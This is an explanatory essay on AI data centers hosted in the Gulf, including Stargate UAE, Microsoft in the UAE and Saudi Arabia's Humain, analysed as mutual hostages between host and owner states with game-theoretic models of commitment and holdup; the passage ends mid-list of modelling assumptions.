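# Hosted AI compute as a mutual hostage between host and owner states

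## What is hosted AI compute, and what has each side committed?

Hosted AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that is located in one country while another country's companies or laws control its chips, models or both. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The owner state is the country whose companies own or run the machines, or whose laws govern the chips and models inside. In most current cases, this is the United States. American firms have run cloud data centers abroad for years, but the plans of 2025 and 2026 are much larger. Some of the largest are in the Persian Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer land, electricity and state money and want American chips in return.

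Each side holds something the other values. The host has physical access to the buildings, power supply and machines, while the owner state can cut off chips, updates and models. Economists call an asset a hostage if a party would lose it by breaking a promise. Having hostages on both sides may make a partnership more stable, or it may tempt each government to pressure the other. Much depends on what each side has committed and where it is, which is harder to establish in the present deals than the announcements suggest.

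### What a cluster needs, and why companies look abroad

A cluster is a large group of AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), wired together to work as one machine. The industry measures clusters by the electricity they draw. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans to run about 21,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on 70 megawatts (MW), according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, would power about 300,000 chips.

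Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, the chips spend a long run adjusting the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up a model. They exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links to one another. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and a company can spread it over many sites. Inference works better near the people who use it, while training can go almost anywhere with enough power, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains. Which of the two will fill the new sites is uncertain. The International Energy Agency holds that AI's energy use has already shifted decisively toward inference, but the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the trend was unclear.

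Electricity is the most obvious reason to build abroad. A large site needs about as much power as a city, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Gulf governments offer cheap energy and quick permits. They also offer capital, which matters to developers that depend on private investors, in an industry where the largest cloud companies may together spend over a trillion dollars a year by 2027. And data centers face little local opposition there. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026 by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

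None of this makes building abroad necessary. Brookings also notes that the United States is one of the fastest places in the world to get power to a data center, and that developers there increasingly build their own generators on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Polls measure sentiment, not how many projects have moved. The case for going abroad is strongest for inference that serves foreign users. The American and Emirati governments advertise the Abu Dhabi site as being within 3,200 km of nearly half the world's population.

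### Five layers of control

To speak of "the owner" of a data center hides at least five things that different parties can control.

Land and power are on the host's side almost by definition. Even where a foreign company builds its own generators, the fuel, water and roads it needs run through the host's territory.

The building may belong to a local developer, a foreign cloud company or a fund. Its owner need not own anything inside it.

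The owner and the user of the chips can be different parties. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a U.S. site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At sites abroad, the owner and user can also be in different countries.

Model weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer can therefore lose control of the weights without losing any machines. It can also keep the weights out of a country while its chips stay there.

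The last layer is law. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle), so an American company running a data center in Abu Dhabi falls under both governments. The United States has a further claim under export law, because it licenses sales of advanced chips to the UAE and sets security conditions on the buyer. How much control these legal claims give either government depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

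The term "owner state" can therefore mislead, because a cluster may belong to a host-state company, or even one owned by the host government, that bought American chips under American rules. The United States is then the owner state only because its rules apply to the chips, and it has no property on the site to lose.

### How often the layers split

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a foreign company runs the machines. For each of 193 countries, they asked an AI search tool a standard question about whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. Their dataset covers 775 projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but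 not if it supplied only money or hardware.

Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common, but operation was far more concentrated. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of total value, most of it inside China. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for only 11%. American companies had some role, including finance or hardware, in projects that accounted for 93% of the AI investment.

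The largest gap in the data is that the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of investment value. The American share within the dataset could be from 48%, if none of those projects has an American operator, to 84%, if all of them do. The paper's figure of 53% for foreign operation also looks slightly high, because it appears to include Chinese firms working in China. The breakdown by nationality gives about 49%.

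From these numbers the researchers made a global estimate. They took a market research firm's figure that 54% of the world's computing capacity stands in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the American government has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's capacity, or 80% using the share for AI projects. Both figures are rough because they use investment value as a proxy for computing power and count planned projects alongside finished ones, and because China publishes little about its own projects. The wording of the search may also have favored projects that governments call sovereign. These doubts don't undermine the narrower finding that many governments that built data centers at home to gain independence handed their operation to foreigners.

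Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements. Those agreements divide the layers more deliberately.

### The bargain of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a plan for a 5 GW AI campus covering 10 square miles, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The governments reserved the computing resources for American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest clouds, and for approved cloud providers, with checks on who the customers are.

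Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the Emirati government interfered with the campus, it would damage the property, or at least the business, of a company controlled by one of its own senior officials.

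The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that Reuters prices at $30 billion. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented it as the first foreign site of its infrastructure program and stressed its coordination with the American government. Reuters does not divide the $30 billion among the partners, so its figure does not show which of them would lose most from a rupture.

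According to Reuters, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for American chips. American concern about those ties had limited the UAE's access to chips under President Biden, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. According to a White House (2025) fact sheet, the UAE committed more broadly to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, as part of a wider pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years. It also committed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones.

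The American commitment is vaguer. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) that the United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of the first gigawatt. Sources told Reuters at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's orders, one year of imports at that level would more than fill Stargate UAE. But that figure was only a reported possibility, and the licenses that companies have disclosed cover far fewer chips.

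Emirati money has gone into American data centers. According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, the state-backed fund MGX had already invested in the American Stargate by the time of the deal. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, reported that in July 2026 a group led by the asset manager BlackRock and MGX completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data center company, at an enterprise value of $40 billion and committed another $5 billion to it. MGX is one of several investors, so the $40 billion does not measure Emirati exposure. Buying an existing company also adds no capacity by itself, although the words "invest in" are loose enough to cover it. The UAE now has property within reach of American law, so each state is exposed to the other.

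### Microsoft, Humain and an allied case

Microsoft's position in the UAE is much closer to that of a typical foreign investor with physical assets in the country. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total commitment at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. By the end of 2025 it would have spent $1.5 billion on a stake in G42, $4.6 billion on data centers and $1.2 billion on running costs. From 2026 to 2029 it planned to spend another $5.5 billion on infrastructure and $2.4 billion on running costs. About two thirds of the total, or $10 billion, is capital spending. If relations sour, Microsoft can stop paying the running costs, but it can't move the buildings out of the country.

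American licenses issued during the Biden years let Microsoft accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs in the UAE, and a September 2025 license allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. In consultation with both governments, Microsoft and G42 also drew up and signed a binding agreement on security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft uses these machines to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for Emirati ministries, companies and consumers, so a shutdown would hurt local users immediately. Emirati companies also wanted their own chips, and Microsoft described its license as a first step toward that, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

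Saudi Arabia has gone furthest toward owning the machines. Humain belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, with the oil company Aramco holding 49%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog. In November 2026, Humain signed for two state loans, up to $293 million for GPUs drawing about 25 MW and up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Saudi Arabia pays for both the power and the chips, so American leverage comes mainly from law and supply. Saudi Arabia also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States across all sectors, which a White House (2025) fact sheet announced during the same Gulf tour.

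The Saudi figures also give a rough idea of what each layer costs. Humain has tendered a 100 MW data center in Riyadh with an estimated construction contract of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is $10 million per megawatt, compared with $30 million for Stargate UAE as a whole. If the two projects are comparable, chips and other equipment make up around two thirds of the value of a finished cluster. Humain's chip loan is only about $12 million per megawatt, which suggests a lower share unless the loan covers just part of the price. The grid connection, which everything else needs to run, costs less than half a million dollars per megawatt.

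Among allied democracies, the nearest parallel is Canada, where Microsoft announced a "$19B AI investment" in December 2025. That sum is for the whole country, not one cluster. Canada is a treaty ally, so an outright seizure there is hard to imagine, but the laws of the host and owner states still overlap. Brookings warns that even close allies have their own powers to compel access to data and their own rules about where data must stay.

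The table compares the four cases. Its entries on possible losses are inferences from the terms above, and no published source lists them in this form.

| Case | Who pays | Who operates | What the host could lose | What the American side could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 and partners; split of the $30 billion not public | OpenAI and Oracle | Its construction spending, future chips, access to leading models, investments in the United States | Capacity, any chips its companies own, model weights kept on site |
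| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft, with G42 as partner | AI and cloud services for its government and economy | About $10 billion of capital spending, and its stake in G42 |
| Humain | The Saudi state and outside investors | Humain, with American suppliers | Money spent on chips and grid; later chip generations | Sales, and capacity promised to American customers |
| Microsoft in Canada | Microsoft | Microsoft | Services and further investment | Data centers and equipment |

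### What is running

Far less capacity is running than the governments announced. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026 that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were complete, with a capacity of 200 MW, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus. Their completion does not show that chips are running inside them. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that work continued during the war with Iran once the state-backed companies had taken steps to protect their staff.

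The remaining 4 GW are now less certain. Four sources told Reuters that after Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026, Emirati officials began considering whether to spread the later phases over several sites, though G42 said work was going as planned. Electricity is also a limit, because at full size the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

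Some machines in Saudi Arabia do serve customers. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain, Cisco and the chipmaker AMD announced that a cluster of AMD chips had gone live and that they would add up to 250 MW from 2027. Humain's Nvidia deployment lags behind what it announced. In November 2025 Humain spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years, but its expansion of October 2026 covers about 27,000 GPUs, using 84 MW. Of that, 50 MW would go to an unnamed American customer, with a target of June 2027 and final agreements still to come, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An American company would then rent computing from a Saudi state company that had bought American chips, so the terms "host" and "owner" would fit the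 parties poorly.

Humain's largest sites are at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that builders have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. A 6 GW campus has a contractor for its basic infrastructure, but its design is not yet final, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

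The AI chips hosted in the Gulf are still a tiny share of the world's stock. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that just over 60 of the largest sites hold the equivalent of 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 27% of all deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though the figure is rough because some of those sites are still under construction. An H100 does roughly the work of three A100s, so all the chips that Microsoft had licenses to bring into the UAE by late 2025 are equivalent to about 27,000 H100s, or 0.06% of the total. Losing them would be costly for Microsoft and painful for its Emirati customers, but it would barely reduce America's overall supply of computing power. Losing a completed 5 GW campus would reduce that supply much more.

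## When does a hostage make a promise believable?

A government's promise is believable when the government would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Two governments can therefore each have a great deal to lose and still have no reason to trust each other, because either might gain even more by breaking its word. Economists and strategists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly using examples of kings, kidnappers and factories. They did not write about data centers, so applying their theory to hosted compute is an inference.

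### Promises without a court

An actor commits to a course of action by making it impossible or harmful to itself to back out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Inside a country, courts make many promises credible. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the "right to be sued" is valuable to a company because few people would lend money to a company that no court could force to pay.

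Schelling also described a case in which no court could enforce a promise. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. He can't rely on the prisoner's promise of silence, because once free the prisoner has no reason to keep it. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then free him, because the risk of exposure would give him a reason to stay silent. Rulers who exchanged hostages in earlier centuries relied on the same logic.

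People can also bind themselves to pressure someone else. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but signs an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The recipient of a promise can waive it, but the buyer bets with an outsider so that the seller can't release him. A government does much the same when it passes a law against exporting chips except on its own terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it serves extortion as well as cooperation.

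In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) extended the idea to nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers that leave their cities undefended have in effect exchanged their populations as hostages, without moving anyone. He also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia as a guarantee against an American surprise attack. He saw a weakness in all such schemes because neither side can see what the other really values. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her.

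### Specialized investment

The economist Oliver Williamson brought hostages into the study of business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He was interested in irreversible, specialized investments, which are worth much less outside the relationship they serve. A grid connection to a desert data center campus is an example.

Such investments support both credible commitments and credible threats. Williamson describes credible commitments as "reciprocal acts designed to safeguard a relationship", and they help allies to trade. Credible threats are one-sided moves to gain an advantage over a rival, as when a company builds an oversized factory to scare competitors out of its market. Williamson thought that commitments were the more fundamental subject and that threats usually harmed society.

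Whether hosted compute works as a commitment depends on whether both states are exposed. The United States and the UAE both are, through Microsoft's data centers in the UAE and Emirati investments in American ones. Together these investments look more like a commitment than either does alone. But the size of an investment does not indicate what it will be used for. The United States could use its control over chips to enforce the deal's security terms or to extract an unrelated concession.

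The text *credible commitments*, from the University of California, San Diego, explains that a threat burdens its maker if it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker if it succeeds. By then the other side has already done its part, and the promiser has only its own obligation left to meet. The prospect of losing the hostage has to outweigh the temptation to cheat at that point.

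### The trust game with a hostage

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) surveys his work with Jeroen Weesie on how large a hostage must be. They use a game with two players, a trustor and a trustee. The trustor first decides whether to trust the trustee. If the trustor declines, each player gets a payoff of P. If the trustor goes ahead, the trustee can either honor the trust or abuse it. Honoring it gives each player R. Abusing it gives the trustee a larger payoff, T, and leaves the trustor with S, which is less than P.

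Suppose P is 0, R is 10, T is 16 and S is −8. A trustee who cares only about these payoffs will take 16 over 10. The trustor foresees this and declines, because 0 is better than −8. Both then get 0, although both could have had 10.

Now let the trustee first hand over a hostage worth H to the trustee, and lose it only by abusing the trust. Abuse then pays T − H, so the trustee honors the trust if R ≥ T − H, which is the same as:

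H ≥ T − R

In the example, the hostage must be worth more than 6, because at exactly 6 the trustee is indifferent. A hostage of 4 is too small, since abuse would still leave the trustee with 12, but a hostage of 7 is enough because it reduces that to 9. The trustee has good reason to post the hostage without any pressure, since doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 10. If everything goes well, the trustee gets the hostage back and loses only what it spent on making the arrangement.

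How large the hostage must be depends on how much its owner could gain by cheating, not on the overall size of the deal. A $30 billion data center would be too small if its owner could gain $40 billion by breaking the promise, while a $1 billion stake would be ample if the gain were $500 million.

### When both sides can cheat

Only the trustee can cheat in this game, but in most agreements between states both sides can cheat. Raub reports that he and Weesie extended the result to two-sided dilemmas, though only for players who know each other's payoffs.

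In the same example, each side gets 10 if both keep their promises and 0 if both cheat. A side that cheats alone gets 16 and leaves the other with −8. Now each side also posts a hostage, which it forfeits by cheating. If the hostages are worth 7, a side that expects the other to keep its promise will keep its own, because cheating would leave it with 9 instead of 10. But a side that expects the other to cheat will cheat too, because it would end up with −7 rather than −8. Mutual promise-keeping and mutual cheating are therefore both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects. Only hostages worth more than 8 make keeping the promise the better choice in both cases. Hostages that are large enough while two governments are on good terms could therefore become too small once each begins to suspect the other.

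The hostages do not have to be equal, but each must be worth more to its giver than the giver could gain by cheating. If the host state could gain 6 by cheating and the owner state only 3, exchanging hostages worth 4 each would deter the owner state but not the host state.

### What the future can do instead

Future business can replace some or all of a hostage. Suppose that the players of the original trust game meet every year, and that the trustor never trusts again after one abuse. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff next year. It is lower if the trustee is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. A trustee who cheats loses R − P in every later year, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. The promise holds if the hostage and the lost future together cover the temptation:

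H + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Without a hostage, the promise in the example holds if δ is at least 0.375. A trustee with a δ of 0.2 values the future at only 2.5, and would need a hostage of 3.5 for the promise to hold.

Schelling used this logic to recommend dividing large bargains into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, whoever gives first may be cheated. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and each has a reason to keep going. American chip licenses for the UAE partly follow this pattern. Microsoft's came in stages, so Washington could see how the company handled the first chips before it approved more. Buildings and grid connections are harder to divide. A long future also has a drawback, because governments that expect to live with an agreement for decades have more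 reason to fight over its terms.

The method breaks down if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last round the trustee has no future dealings to lose, so it cheats. Because the players expect this, the trustee has no reason to be honest in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) proves that deposits can solve this problem. After each round, players can choose to place money with a neutral intermediary, which refunds it at the end unless someone has cheated. Because they can build up the deposit gradually, its cost to them stays limited while the amount at stake grows with the length of the game.

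Two rounds of the example show the effect. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the trustee deposits 7 after the first round. In the second round, the trustee gets 17 for honoring trust (10 plus the refund of 7) and 16 for cheating. In the first round, honoring trust and paying the deposit is worth 10 − 7 + (0.9 × 17) = 18.3, which is also more than the 16 from cheating. The trustee loses 0.7 because the deposit is returned a round later. But the mechanism needs an intermediary that both sides believe will follow the refund rule, and the United States and a Gulf state have no obvious candidate.

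### Binding, compensating and signaling

According to Raub, a hostage can encourage trust in three ways. It makes abuse of trust unprofitable for the giver, as in the basic game. It may also compensate the holder for a loss, and it may signal what kind of partner the giver is.

Raub illustrates the difference with an employer that pays to train a new employee, who might then leave for another job. The employee could sign a contract to repay part of the training costs if they leave early, which would bind the employee and compensate the employer. Or the employee could buy a house near the office. Losing the house would be painful for the employee, but the employer would gain nothing from it.

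Buying the house also signals that the employee expects to stay, because someone who expects an outside offer would lose more by settling there. In Raub's model, a hostage can separate reliable partners from unreliable ones only if the reliable ones lose less by posting it. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China may work this way. A government that has already chosen American technology gives up little by making that promise, while one that hopes to play the United States and China against each other gives up a great deal.

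Compensation matters most when things can go wrong without anyone cheating. Suppose the trustee honors the trust, but with probability q an accident still leaves the trustor with −8. The trustor then expects 10(1 − q) − 8q, which falls below zero once q exceeds about 56%. If q is 60%, the trustor will go ahead only if it receives at least 1.3 from the hostage when an accident occurs.

Experiments give some support to this part of the theory. Raub cites his own tests with Gideon Keren, published as *Hostages as a commitment device* in 1993, and later studies by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens. He concludes that hostages with compensation strongly affect trust and cooperation, but gives no effect sizes.

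People also trust each other more than the basic model predicts. In the standard experiment, one player chooses how much money to send to another, the experimenter usually triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender should send nothing. In practice, senders typically send about half of their money, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) cites a meta-analysis of 162 such experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, in which receivers returned some of the money on average. Promises alone are less dependable. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) describes one experiment in which about 41% of participants broke their promises, and another in which trust grew over repeated rounds and then often fell suddenly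 near the end.

These results are weak evidence about governments, which face far larger stakes and answer to many people at home. The experimenters also set and enforced the rules, so a participant who held a hostage could not simply keep it.

### The holder's temptation

Outside a laboratory, the holder may prefer keeping the hostage to honoring the agreement. Raub, following Williamson, calls this danger the "expropriation hazard". In Williamson's standard illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally and must pledge one should send the less beautiful one, because the other court will be less tempted to keep her.

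The two-sided game shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each side's hostage is worth v to the side that holds it, and that a side that cheats keeps what it holds. Cheating now brings in an extra v, so the hostage that each side has posted must satisfy:

H ≥ T − R + v

If v is 3, the minimum in the example rises from 6 to 9. If every hostage is worth half as much to its holder as to its giver, the minimum is 12. If the two sides exchange equal sums of cash, no sum is large enough, because a cheater loses its own deposit but keeps the other's. A neutral intermediary solves this problem by holding both deposits.

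The compensation that encourages trust in experiments is therefore dangerous where nobody can enforce the return of a hostage, because the holder has a reason to provoke the other side into a breach or to claim that one has happened. Vague promises make such claims easier. Schelling noted that nobody can reliably check a promise to increase exports "as much as possible", so negotiators may have to settle on an arbitrary but measurable amount. The American promise to the UAE is also loosely worded, so Washington could do very little and claim to have kept it, while Abu Dhabi could call almost any delay a breach.

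A foreign cluster is a hostage for the owner state's promise to keep supplying chips and services, because American companies could lose the site in a rupture. But it also makes it more tempting for the host state to break its own promise to leave the site alone. Each new building strengthens the owner's promise but may weaken the host's, depending on how much the host could do with the machines without the owner's help.

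### What makes a good hostage

A good hostage is painful for the giver to lose and of little use to the holder. It is also unlikely to be lost by accident, and the giver can count on getting it back by keeping the promise.

Medieval rulers paid attention to the first of these properties. According to the Magna Carta Project, King John of England preferred sons to daughters and often insisted on legitimate children, because a hostage had to matter to the giver. Even a son might not be enough to make the giver comply. The History Jar's *medieval hostages* (2022) recounts that John Marshal defied King Stephen during the English civil war of the 12th century while the king held Marshal's young son William, who was nearly hanged.

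Hosted compute adds a complication, because the party making the promise may not own the hostage. Microsoft would bear the loss of its data centers in the UAE, but the American government, which may care less about that loss, decides whether to license more chips. Government and owner are more closely connected on the Emirati side, because the national security adviser controls G42.

Accidents limit how large a hostage can usefully be. In the basic game, a trustee would post a hostage of any size, since an honest trustee always gets it back. Raub's fuller model removes this odd result by allowing for accidents. In a simplified version, a trustee who keeps the promise still loses the hostage with probability q, and loses nothing else. Keeping the promise then gives the trustee R − qH, and breaking it gives T − H. The trustee has reason to keep the promise if H ≥ (T − R)/(1 − q), but will post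 the hostage only if H ≤ (R − P)/q.

| Chance of losing the hostage by accident | Smallest hostage that binds | Largest hostage the trustee would post |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | No limit |
| 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 12 | 20 |
| 60% | 15 | 16.7 |
| Above 62.5% | None works | None works |

As the risk of losing the hostage by accident grows, the hostage must be larger to have the same effect, but the giver becomes less willing to post it. Legal and other costs further narrow the range of workable hostages. For a data center in the Gulf, such accidents include an attack by a third country, which neither partner can rule out.

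The last property depends on the holder, who has to return the hostage if the promise is kept and take it if the promise is broken, but might not do either. In 1209 King William of Scotland sent his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John, who was supposed to marry them to his sons. Weikert (2016), in *The Princesses Who Might have been Hostages*, notes that no such marriage had taken place by 1215, when the sisters were still in England. Historians disagree about whether the sisters were formally hostages, but they were valuable to John as brides for his family or his allies, and their father had no way to get them back.

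King Stephen was entitled by the custom of the time to hang his young hostage, William Marshal, but could not bring himself to do it. More generally, according to a set of exam notes on Williamson's article, the holder of a hostage will do whatever serves its interests when the time comes, regardless of the agreement. This objection has force if the holder must choose to carry out the penalty, especially if doing so would harm the holder, but less if the loss is automatic. An employee who takes a distant job has to give up the house near the office, whatever the employer does. Likewise, an American company that withdrew from the UAE would leave its buildings behind even if the Emirati government did not seize them. Emirati investments in the United States are different, because Washington would have to decide to freeze or confiscate them and then defend the decision to other foreign investors.

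### From companies to states

Companies that exchange hostages can usually go to court as a last resort. States have no court that can compel them to keep an agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must prefer at every point to stay in it.

Yarbrough and Yarbrough, who had written about economic "hostages" in trade agreements in 1986, applied Williamson's ideas to trade policy in *Cooperation in the liberalization of international trade* (1987). They wanted to explain why countries had opened their markets in such different ways. Britain did so mostly on its own in the 19th century, the main exception being a treaty with France. After the Second World War, many countries negotiated together under American leadership, and by the 1980s smaller groups were making their own agreements.

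Specialized investment helps explain the difference. If a country raises its tariffs, an exporter that has built factories or trained workers for that market alone could lose much of its investment, while one whose goods sell equally well anywhere has little to fear. Countries with such specialized exporters want some protection before they commit themselves. A dominant power may provide it by punishing those who break the rules. Otherwise the partners can make themselves vulnerable to each other, so that a state that closes its market risks its own exporters' access to the other's.

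Hosted compute resembles the second kind of trade, with large investments made for one partner and no outside enforcer. But trade usually consists of many transactions by many companies, so governments can answer a small violation with a small penalty. That is harder with a few very large data centers. A tariff dispute can go through many rounds before either side suffers serious harm, whereas a host state that took over a gigawatt cluster would lose most of its partner's trust at once. The balance between the partners can also change faster than they can adjust their hostages, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that abrupt shifts in power create commitment problems even among great powers.

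## What can a host state demand once a cluster is running?

A company planning a data center abroad has the most bargaining power before it builds, when several governments may be competing for the project. Once the site is running, the company can't take the buildings, grid connection or cooling system with it, so the host can ask for better terms. Economists call it holdup when one side demands more after the other has made an investment it can't abandon without a large loss.

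### How holdup works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains holdup with the example of a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The remaining $3,000 is the quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns in its present use above its running cost and its value in the next best use.

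The owner makes no real profit from this, because buying and installing the press cost the equivalent of $4,000 a day. But that money is already spent, so if nobody else nearby wants the press, the publisher can cut the rent almost to $2,500 and the owner will still do better by staying. If a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first must pay at least that and can take only $2,000 of the quasi-rent.

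The publisher can seek a lower rent without openly breaking the contract, by claiming that business is bad and that he will have to close unless the rent falls. The press owner can likewise seek better terms by inventing breakdowns, since a newspaper can't wait while its publisher looks for another press. Even an illegal threat may work, because a stoppage does damage long before a court rules on it. In a footnote, Klein and his coauthors called the relevance to investment in unstable countries "painfully obvious".

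*AI Data Center Buildout*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, applies the argument to AI. It says that governments now compete for data centers with tax breaks and quick permits, but that a host has more practical leverage after the investor has spent its money. The firm represents investors in such disputes and has a commercial interest in the risk, but its reasoning follows the economic theory closely.

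Some of the damage from holdup comes before anyone has built anything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. Suppose a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run that its contract with a printer does not mention. If the printer owns the press, the printer decides whether to do the run. The two will probably agree, since both can gain, but the printer will get a larger share than if the publisher owned the press. Both sides foresee such bargaining and invest less in anything whose returns the other could later claim.

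This can stop a good project. For example, a company could spend $100 million on a data center that would earn $150 million after running costs. If it left after building, it could recover $20 million. If the host can reopen the terms at that point and the two sides split the $130 million at stake equally, the company ends up with $85 million. That is less than it spent, so it never builds, and the host loses its share of the $50 million of value the project would have created. Grossman and Hart wrote about companies, which can sell control of an asset to each other, but a state can't fully sell its control over what happens on its territory because it can always change the law.

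The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern between governments and foreign companies, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), Vernon argued that the first agreement favors the company, but that the host gains power as the company's assets become hostages, and then imposes new conditions. Mines and oil fields are the standard examples.

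### How far could a host raise its price?

How much a host state can demand depends on what leaving would cost the operator. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, models the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. It estimates that an American site would have a life-cycle value of about $10 billion, which is the present value of all cash flows over twelve years plus the value of the business at the end. The estimate assumes that the operator earns $10 an hour from each Nvidia GB200 chip, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years, with future income discounted at about 6% a year. At first, the full site would bring in nearly $200 million a month.

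Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the cluster's life-cycle value by $441 million, less than the $543 million lost by opening a year late. A company choosing between two sites should therefore be willing to pay more than twice as much for power at the site that can open a year sooner.

Phillips-Robins and his coauthors built the model to compare locations and did not study holdup. No published estimate seems to exist of how far a host could raise its price once a cluster is running, but their figures allow a rough one. It rests on these assumptions:

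- The operator owns the chips and can take them out of the country.
- It can find another site at the original power price.
- It expects the host's higher price to be permanent.
- A new building with power and cooling costs $1 billion, in line with Humain's tender for a 100 MW site in Riyadh.
- While the chips are out of use, the operator loses $200 million a month.

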